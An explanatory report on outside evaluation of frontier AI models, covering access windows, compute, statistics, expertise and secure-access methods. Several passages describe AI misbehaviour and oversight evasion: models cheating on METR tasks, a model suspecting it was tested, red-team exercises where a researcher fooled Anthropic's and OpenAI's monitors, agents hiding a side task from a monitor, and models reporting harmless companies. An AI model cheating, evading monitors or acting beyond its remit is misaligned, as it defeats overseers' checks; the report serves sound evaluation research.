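METR had 11 weeks at Anthropic, long enough to change its mind more than once about what might slow the company's research. Most outside evaluators get far less time, and they spend much of it on work that produces no results.

### Where the days go

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work behind its time-horizon estimates. Evaluators first set up access to the model and learn how it behaves. For an unreleased model, they also have to arrange access controls and debug an unfamiliar interface. For a model with public weights, they need a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks.

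Evaluators then choose a scaffold and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks to remove failures unrelated to the model's ability. They keep these tasks out of the final test, because otherwise they might tune the scaffold to the test and overstate the result.

METR runs the model six times on each task in its main set, about 1,000 runs in all. This would take about a day if nothing went wrong, but the software breaks or a task needs fixing, and METR has to restart runs. Language models and keyword searches then flag possible cheating, several people review the flagged runs, and the team checks that the model had enough tokens to finish. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks, even with the tasks already written.

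Fixing tasks takes a lot of work. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it removed 15 of the 170 existing tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could cheat too easily. METR had already used the suite on 33 models, yet almost a third of the tasks needed repair or removal. Tasks that evaluators write in a hurry for one new model are unlikely to have fewer faults.

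Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build scaffolds for the particular model or rerun failed tests. They rely instead on public benchmarks, basic prompting and shared tools. Most of the work they skip is elicitation, so a short window tends to make a model look weaker than it is. Skipping transcript review can make a model look stronger than it is, because cheating may be counted as success. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success would have raised METR's estimate of the model's time horizon more than twentyfold.

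### Three days to five weeks

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. That is enough time, by METR's account of its own work, to run an existing test suite and spend two or three weeks on something new.

The table compares this with the access evaluators have had. The figures for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 come from the Future of Life Institute and show the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release, so others may have had less.

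| Model | Who had the access | Length of access | In business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | AISI and Apollo Research | A week at most | 5 or fewer |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Evaluator with the longest access | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks | 10 to 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Evaluator with the longest access | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks | 15 to 25 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Evaluator with the longest access | More than 5 weeks | Over 25 |
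| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

Only Grok 4's testing window clearly passed the 20-day mark, and xAI did not name the evaluators. The two windows from 2026 were at most half that long, although the newer models are harder to test.

Evaluators can sometimes collect a large sample in a short time. Apollo reported 10,000 runs of one simulated task from its three days with GPT-6 Astra, because it could run an existing test automatically. But three days rarely leave time for a second experiment to explain a surprising result from the first. Apollo found that the model often suspected it was being tested, but could not determine how much of the model's good behaviour was due to this suspicion.

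Usage limits can further reduce how much testing evaluators can do in the time they have. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and xAI gave evaluators higher quotas than ordinary customers but still capped their requests or tokens, while Z.ai set no limits. If an evaluation requires 1,000 runs of 5 million tokens each, a cap of 500 million tokens a day means that work that might take one day takes ten, and any reruns count toward the same cap.

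### Why developers keep windows short

The simplest reason for companies to keep evaluations short is that a long one can delay a launch. It also ties up employees who supervise access and answer questions. Anthropic has said that it had to provide significant science and engineering support to work with METR. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could reduce this burden by appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation and by following a standard protocol instead of negotiating each time.

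The more serious reason is that models keep changing. A 20-day window has to start while the developer is still working on the model, so evaluators may test a version that differs too much from the one customers get. Early results alone are therefore not enough, but this is a poor reason to make evaluators start late, because the setup, the new tasks and much of the scaffold will carry over to the final version. Evaluators can then repeat the most important tests on that version, which takes days rather than weeks if nothing breaks. They may still have to adjust a scaffold that suited the earlier version better.

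Developers have dealt with the problem in different ways. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it released the same version of Grok 4 that had gone through the final round of safety tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside evaluators sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, and Anthropic tried to reproduce them on both the early snapshots and the final model. Anthropic's approach saves time before release, but it leaves the developer to run the most important test, the one on the final model.

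OpenAI deployed GPT-5 broadly to its own staff before outside evaluators had finished testing it. Giving evaluators access on the same day as employees would allow them more time without delaying the public release, and their results would also help assess the risks of using the model inside the company.

### Attempts, tokens and tools

Computing power determines how often evaluators can let a model try a task and how long each try can last. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

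1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that succeeds 3% of the time has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 95% chance in a hundred. An attacker who can recognise a success and tolerate failures cares more about the chance of at least one success than about the average success rate. OpenAI made this kind of estimate for gpt-oss, with a figure of 367 attempts per hacking challenge.

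Extra attempts help much less when the failures have a common cause. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average on a single attempt is 50%, and six attempts raise the share of tasks it solves at least once to 66%. If it instead had a 50% chance on every task, six attempts would raise that share to 98%. Evaluators can't tell which case applies unless they run each task several times.

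The length of an attempt also matters. METR stops a run when it reaches a limit on tokens or time, and a failure at that point may be due more to the limit than to the model's ability. To see how results change with spending, METR devised the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI model and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains how METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

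METR used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model to calculate that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six models an already highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 increased the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

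The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 spent on people would have bought a gain of about 4%, so even the best model did better than people on a small budget and much worse on a large one. An evaluator who stopped every run at $1,000 would not have seen people overtake the best model. METR stresses that its figure for human costs is very uncertain, and the contest covers only one narrow kind of research. On other tasks, additional spending might keep improving results for longer, and evaluators can find out where the gains stop only by paying for runs beyond that point.

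Tools and scaffolds also change the score, though not always by much. When METR moved to different evaluation software in January, it ran five models on the same tasks with both systems. The estimated horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and GPT-4o had statistically significant differences in task scores, and both scored higher with the old system. On the enlarged suite, o3's horizon was nearly the same with either system. Both systems were general-purpose, so the comparison does not show how much evaluators could gain by building tools for one model and one kind of task.

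### What ten attempts can show

Suppose a model takes over a simulated network in three of ten attempts. The obvious estimate of its success rate is 30%, but quite different rates could easily have produced the same result. The 95% interval runs from about 7%, the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, to about 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would occur just as rarely.

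Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many runs. The last column shows the cost of each result at $10,000 a run, the maximum in METR's NanoGPT experiment.

| Result | 95% interval | Cost at $10,000 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | $100,000 |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% | $1 million |
| 300 of 1,000 | 27% to 33% | $10 million |

Comparing models is even harder. When each model gets only ten attempts, a model can succeed twice as often as its predecessor by chance, with six successes to three. If two equally capable models had nine successes between them, they would split them at least that unevenly 37% of the time.

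Evaluators with a fixed budget also have to choose between running more tasks and making more attempts at each. More tasks are usually better for estimating an average score, but evaluators who want to know whether the model can carry out one particular attack need to repeat that attack. For the hardest work, they may not have this choice because too few tasks exist.

### Running out of hard tasks

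METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. To place *h* accurately, evaluators need tasks on both sides of it, including many that the model fails.

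Suppose *β* is 1 and the hardest tasks in a suite all take eight hours. A model with a horizon of 20 hours would succeed on 71% of them, and one with a horizon of 60 hours on 88%. If each model attempted 31 such tasks once, they would average about 22 and 27 successes. Chance alone can easily shift either count by two or three, so the evaluator would have trouble distinguishing two models whose horizons differ by a factor of three.

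METR's suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. Before January it had only 14 such long tasks, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate. The larger suite reduced that to 2.3 times. But the interval was wide again for Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives it as 5 to 66 hours, because too few tasks were hard enough to set an upper limit. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with this suite.

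Changing the tasks can also change the trend. METR found that horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one, even though the two suites shared most of their tasks. However, METR also used a somewhat different set of models for the new estimate.

Long tasks are expensive partly because evaluators have to find out how long people take to complete them. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the model, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If two people succeed in 4 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is 8 hours. But METR had measured times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In its February progress report, METR (2026) said it would have to build much longer tasks, since most of the original ones took its contractors eight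 hours or less.

Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and cost $480,000 at $150 an hour, even if nobody failed. Each attempt would take four full working days. Evaluators therefore have to build and time such tasks before they get access to a new model. Otherwise, a 20-day access window helps little.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include the uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the successful times alone make such tasks look easier than they are. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor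 of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate. An error that grows with the length of the task could still make the trend itself wrong. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, for instance, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

Human time is also an inconsistent measure of how hard a task is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, and rose at a nearly steady rate elsewhere. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are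 tenfold increases. A company that sets a safety threshold in hours of human work should not assume that each doubling represents the same advance.

### Work that a program cannot score

METR's suite is also limited because a program can check nearly all the answers, which isn't true of most professional work. Longer tasks of the same kind would not remove this limit. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

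On 20 November 2026 METR published an update that tried to cover more of this work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. They added tasks that people would need far longer to complete and more open-ended tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

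In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, although within a year performance had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Presumably a design can clear that bar without being good enough for METR to use. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

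Automatic checking helps explain the gap. Developers can use it to reward a model during training, which has produced large gains in coding and mathematics. Evaluators use it because it makes testing cheap. The cheapest tests therefore tend to measure the skills that training has improved most, and someone who reads only those scores may overestimate what the model can do on other tasks. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, though people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

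Neither kind of test is enough for a risk evaluator. A program can score some dangerous work, such as breaking into a network, because it has a clear end point. It can't score the choice of a promising research direction in the same way, though models' ability to make that choice matters a great deal for how far AI could speed up its own development. If three researchers each spent an hour on each of 100 answers, the scoring alone would take 300 hours, nearly eight weeks of one person's working time. The scores would be opinions on a coarse scale, from which nobody could calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

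## Expertise and staffing

Even with full access, months of time and a large computing budget, evaluators who lack expertise can choose the wrong task, misjudge the answers or draw a conclusion that their results don't support. To score a research plan, for example, they have to know what a good one looks like.

### What each skill prevents

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the skills that different kinds of testing need. People who rerun a developer's tests, for example, have to understand both the model and the danger they are testing for. People who attack safeguards need to know details such as the alternative notations for a chemical compound, because a filter that recognises one may miss another.

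| Skill | What the specialist does | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Judges whether instructions would work in a laboratory | Treating fluent but wrong instructions as dangerous, or overlooking a correct step |
| Offensive cyber security | Judges whether an exercise resembles a real attack | Mistaking skill at puzzles for the ability to break into a company |
| Nuclear weapons, with security clearance | Compares answers with classified knowledge | Not knowing whether an answer is right |
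| Elicitation engineering | Builds scaffolds, prompts and training runs | Reporting that a model can't do something when the set-up failed |
| Statistics and survey design | Sets sample sizes, baselines and the wording of questions | Treating chance or a leading question as a finding |
| Interpretability | Builds probes and checks what they respond to | Trusting a probe that detects something else |
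| Investigation | Compares logs, documents and interviews | Accepting an incomplete account |

The Forum thinks outside assessors may be particularly helpful on classified subjects because developers may lack the data or the expertise. But a specialist with clearance may be unable to explain to the developer, let alone the public, why an answer was dangerous. The problem is milder in biology, but Brundage and colleagues note that even the questions and answer keys of a biosecurity test may contain information that evaluators shouldn't publish.

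Few people have two of these skills at a high level. The Forum says that experts who combine rigorous elicitation with deep knowledge of a particular danger are scarce. A virologist who is new to language models may give up after a poor answer that a better prompt would have fixed. An engineer may get a detailed answer without realising that one of its steps would kill the cells. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations subcontract to specialists, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole result. They also warn that sharing the work among several organisations can dilute accountability.

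### Cases where skill changed the finding

Two kinds of expertise changed the results of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. OpenAI's engineers brought out abilities that the released version's refusals had hidden, and METR's advice led OpenAI to correct a flawed biology test. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), METR reviewed the experiments instead of repeating them because the experiments required infrastructure and technical expertise that are uncommon outside major AI companies.

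Research design can reverse a finding. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers working on their own projects. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet they believed the tools were making them faster, so a survey of the same people would have found a speedup. The result applies to the tools of early 2025 in one setting, but it explains why METR gave so little weight to Anthropic's survey of 16 employees a year later.

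OpenAI has also relied on expert opinion about biology. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only model and asked them to try biological scenarios of their own. The specialists then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They are well placed to judge how much it would help an expert, but to score its help to a novice they have to guess what a beginner would do with the advice, and a large trial suggests that experts are bad at guessing this.

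### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used non-pathogenic materials and kept the tasks biologically separate.

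The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Nobody received a protocol or technical instruction, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

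That looks like evidence that the models gave no help, but the trial was too small to show it. To detect a rise in the success rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs roughly

*n* = [*z*_α√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*_β√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting the effect, *z*_α is 1.645 and *z*_β is 1.28. Hong and colleagues expected rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which gives 75 people per group. The tasks turned out to be much harder than that. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have needed about 350 people per group. By the researchers' own calculation, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

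Other measures favoured the AI group. It succeeded more often at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. In an analysis of all the tasks together, added afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

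An analyst could therefore have reported either no effect or a clear benefit from the same data, depending on which result they chose. Hong and colleagues had publicly registered their main measure before the trial began, so readers can tell that the null result came from the planned test and the estimate of 1.4 did not.

The trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time in a biosafety laboratory. Two coordinators carried samples to assessors who didn't know which group had produced them, an independent statistician ran the random assignment, and a three-member committee decided who had attended enough to count as completing the programme. The results appeared almost six months after the last session, and GPT-5 had come out while the trial was still running. No evaluator can run a trial like this in a 10-day window before a release, so it is more useful as a check on the less demanding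 tests that developers use for release decisions.

### Why benchmark scores can't replace it

AI helps novices a great deal on computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. It describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. That is still above the upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval for laboratory tasks, though the comparison is rough because the studies measured different tasks. On one computer-based test, which used long-form virology questions, novices without AI scored slightly higher than those with it.

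Hong and colleagues suggest why good benchmark scores might not carry over to the laboratory. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The AI group requested its first materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones. Some of the work also depends on manual skill and visual observation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

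Participants may also have been poor at getting useful information from the models. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) predicted that beginners would have success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much AI would help them. Specialists who score a model's usefulness to beginners, as OpenAI's panel did, could easily make the same mistake.

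Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The models in the trial date from mid-2025 and are well behind those of late 2026, and a determined attacker might practise with the models for longer than eight weeks. On the other hand, the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder.

### What insiders and outsiders know

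A developer's own evaluators know how the company trained the model, which settings get the best performance from it and what looked odd during development. They can ask the person who built a component instead of sending a questionnaire. They also have software for large training runs, and outside teams would need months to build equivalent tools.

Outsiders may know more about a particular danger, and those who work with several companies can compare practices that no single developer sees. Outsiders are also less attached to the developer's methods. For example, METR describes a three-week exercise inside Anthropic in which a METR researcher played a misbehaving AI agent and tried to get past the software Anthropic had built to watch for such behaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort and found several new vulnerabilities.

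METR noted that the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had. METR thought the same attack would be very hard for a current model, because it would have to do much of that planning in its written reasoning. A security expert who did not know how models work might have reported the vulnerabilities but missed this point.

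According to METR's *Updates*, in October 2026 a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee published a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring, again after three weeks, and again found new vulnerabilities. Both exercises needed access to the company's systems and an outsider's approach.

### A small pool of people

METR's growth gives some idea of the supply of evaluators. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. In October 2024, the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative, raised about $38 million for METR and the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). On 14 August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. In November, its website listed 25 technical and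 seven operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy teams.

Hiring has been harder than that growth might suggest. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a fundraising post that the main constraint on its work was finding excellent researchers and engineers. She added that fundraising partly limited recruitment because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, $71 million would pay for 142 years of work, before any spending on computing or human testers, but AI companies often want to hire the same people.

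Other evaluators partly depend on METR's team. The UK's AISI is among METR's funders and partners. The European AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks, under a contract that provides a small part of METR's income. SecureBio covers a different field and does narrower reviews for Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Counting evaluators can therefore overstate the supply of independent expertise.

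The demands on METR are also heavy. Between 22 September and 5 November 2026, it published five pieces of work on just two companies: an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, the test of OpenAI's monitoring and the assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic.

CNA reported in October that the six METR employees inside Anthropic have access broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. If all six come from METR's 25 technical staff, almost a quarter of that staff now works inside one developer. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that people with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents, and would spend most of their capacity keeping up. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell pointed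 out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive and hoped other developers would copy the arrangement.

Krell is right about how little six people can rule out. Suppose they can read 5% of a company's relevant documents, chosen at random. They have a 40% chance of reading at least one document that reveals a problem if ten do, but only a 5% chance if just one does. Skilled investigators would do better by following leads, and METR's exercises show that one or two people can find serious faults in three weeks. A small team can therefore give strong evidence that something is wrong, but little assurance about the areas it didn't examine.

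Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to enlarge the pool of auditors. One is an accreditation programme with a basic qualification and extra endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. Another is training for academics, who already have many of the technical skills. They also want someone to measure whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

### AI systems as evaluators

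Evaluators can also give some of the work to language models. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a plain-language description of a situation to investigate. An auditor model then acts it out with the model being tested, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools that model tries to use. A judge model reads the conversations and scores them for behaviour such as deception, so that people can read the worst ones first.

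This makes it easy to try many variations of a scenario. In one set of tests, Anthropic gave models evidence of apparent wrongdoing at a fictional company. Some models tried to report the company even when its conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A researcher writing the scenarios by hand might not have thought to include harmless cases.

Automated investigators have weaknesses of their own. In AuditBench the investigator often had the right clue and failed to follow it up. Judges also make mistakes, and a raw count of flagged conversations can be badly misleading. If a judge catches a share *s* of bad conversations and wrongly flags a share *a* of harmless ones, and it flags a share *F* overall, the true share of bad conversations is

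(*F* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

If a judge catches 80% of bad conversations, wrongly flags 5% of the others, and flags 8% of all conversations, then 4% of all conversations are bad.

This correction fails if the judge treats some models differently. Suppose a second model from the judge's own family also misbehaves in 4% of conversations, but the judge accepts its excuses and catches only half of the bad cases. The judge would flag 6.8% of that model's conversations, and the formula would put its true rate at 2.4%. The second model would look considerably safer than the first, although both misbehave equally often. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack ran this risk when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse agents that included copies of the same model.

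Choosing an unrelated judge isn't always a good solution. METR gave AI agents a second task alongside their assigned one and had another model monitor them for signs of it. How accurately the monitor detected the second task depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. When evaluators test the world's most capable model, any unrelated judge is likely to be weaker, and the strongest judge available may be the tested model itself.

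Evaluators can run both kinds of judge and have people examine the disagreements, but that won't reveal cases that both judges miss. To find those, people have to read randomly chosen conversations, separately for each model. If a judge's true catch rate is 80%, estimating it to within ten percentage points requires about 62 confirmed bad cases. When 4% of conversations are bad, reviewers would have to read about 1,550 to find that many. At ten minutes per conversation, that would take one qualified person more than six weeks.

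## Giving access without leaks or accidents

Developers may refuse deep access even to evaluators with the skill and time to use it. Their greatest worry is theft of the weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's filters and train away its refusals. After Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, for example, the whole model, including the weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the leak to human and technical errors made worse by weak protection.

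Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as how they designed and trained a model. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work by Carlini and others showing that outsiders can infer details of a model's size and architecture even from token probabilities. Evaluators who review several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Evaluators can learn dangerous information, such as how to get past a safety classifier they have tested thoroughly. A malicious evaluator could also use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Guarding against these risks takes staff who know how to set up secure access, and a developer may have few of them or need them elsewhere.

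Keeping evaluators out would leave many of these risks in place. Two cases from 2025 involved no evaluators. OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have copied its models by distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. Distillation needs only ordinary API access. US prosecutors also charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI training systems.

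Charnock and colleagues add that the benefits of outside assessments might outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often arrange them voluntarily. This is weak evidence that the same holds for deep access, since most of those voluntary assessments were shallow.

### Which access carries which risk

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with funding from Google. They held three workshops in late 2025, drew on 39 experts in all, and produced an Access–Risk Matrix, which rates how much each type of access could contribute to each type of harm. A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that access, a medium rating means the access helps meaningfully, and a low rating means its contribution is limited or indirect. The table shows five of the matrix's eight kinds of harm. A dash marks combinations that the experts thought did not apply.

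| Type of access | Theft of the model | Copying the developer's methods | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safety controls | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
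| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Tools and scaffolding | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk, because an attacker could plant a backdoor or remove safety training for every later user. They also stress that every type of access carries some risk. They rate the risk of someone bypassing safety controls through ordinary queries as high, and stolen passwords or accounts that nobody closed can make any type of access more dangerous.

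The ratings are the experts' judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and they don't estimate how likely an attack is. Some categories are also too broad to settle a particular request. For example, the category for reading a model's internals covers both downloading the weights, which gives someone the model, and looking at some activations. Activations from a few thousand prompts don't give someone the model, so a developer who withheld them because of the high rating for theft would be citing a risk that comes from downloading the weights.

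RUSI's web page for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. The report pairs each risk with controls and assigns responsibility for them. Developers handle the technical controls, such as credentials that expire automatically. Evaluators share responsibility for most of the others, including secure storage of transcripts and agreements to report a breach. This is a sensible way to use the matrix, because a high risk rating then leads to stronger safeguards before anyone considers refusing access.

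### Testing a model without taking it away

The simplest safeguard is a structured API, which lets evaluators do more than ordinary customers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The evaluator requests an operation, such as returning the activations at one layer or fine-tuning the model on a file of examples. The server checks that the evaluator's account permits the operation, then runs it, records it and returns the result. If the API offers enough operations, evaluators have de facto white-box access.

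The developer has to build and maintain each operation, and evaluators can't run an experiment that nobody planned for. The developer's servers also receive every test question, so evaluators who want to keep their questions secret have to trust the developer not to read them or train on them.

Security limits can also hinder research. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, and the developer caps an evaluator's downloads at one gigabyte a day. Copying the weights would take 1,000 days. But if each layer has 10,000 activations per token, at two bytes each, the evaluator can download one layer's activations for only 50,000 tokens a day, about the length of a short novel. If the developer instead ran the evaluator's probe on its own servers and returned only a two-byte score for each token, the same cap would allow 500 million tokens a day. A download cap does little to prevent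 distillation, however, because the model's written answers take up little space.

Evaluators can also work on the company's premises and hardware. Charnock and colleagues describe safeguards for this from other industries. The company screens visitors and gives them temporary accounts limited to what they need. Visitors read sensitive documents in a dedicated room, sometimes with an escort, and the system logs which files they open. On-site access can cover weights, training data, internal documents and conversations with staff. It takes up employees' time, and evaluators may have to put their own tools and private tests on a system the company controls.

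*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) preferred on-site work but considered it unfeasible as a general system, because no international body had authority to inspect AI companies and governments might suspect foreign inspectors of spying. It recommended voluntary visits in the meantime. Outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack on site at OpenAI, which shows that such visits are practical when a company agrees.

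Secure enclaves are meant to let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The developer and the evaluator first agree on a program. The hardware then issues a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded, and each side checks this statement before sending its encrypted data. The enclave decrypts the weights and the questions, runs the program and releases only the agreed results.

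Because both sides must approve the program in advance, an enclave suits a fixed benchmark much better than an investigation where each result determines the next step. Charnock and colleagues note, citing work from 2024, that all participants still have to be online at the same time. A very skilled attacker might also learn something from the hardware's timing or power use. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising technical way to keep each side's data private, but in March 2025 they wrote that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights.

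A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. The developer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, which commits it to one model without revealing them. The evaluator then supplies the test questions, and the developer runs the model on them and produces a proof that the model with that fingerprint earned the reported score. The evaluator can check this proof without seeing the weights. The developer has to commit to a model before seeing the questions because it could otherwise train the model on them first.

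Such a proof could reassure an evaluator that the developer had not swapped in a safer model for the test. It would not show whether the questions were any good, or let the evaluator explore a surprising answer. Tlaie and Farrell found concrete proposals for proofs about machine-learning models, but it was not yet known whether they would scale to leading language models. They described homomorphic encryption, which performs calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, as far from ready for modern language models.

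In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought enclaves and proofs were still too inefficient on large computations to rely on at scale. APIs and on-site work do not have this problem, and evaluators have already used both with leading models. Developers can therefore grant deeper access without waiting for new cryptography, though evaluators who want to hide their tests from the developer may have to wait.

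### What evaluators have to secure themselves

Outside evaluators hold secrets from companies that compete with one another, which makes them attractive targets. METR described its precautions in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it a codename such as "playful-panda", and staff use the codename even in conversations where everyone knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating the model can query it or see its outputs.

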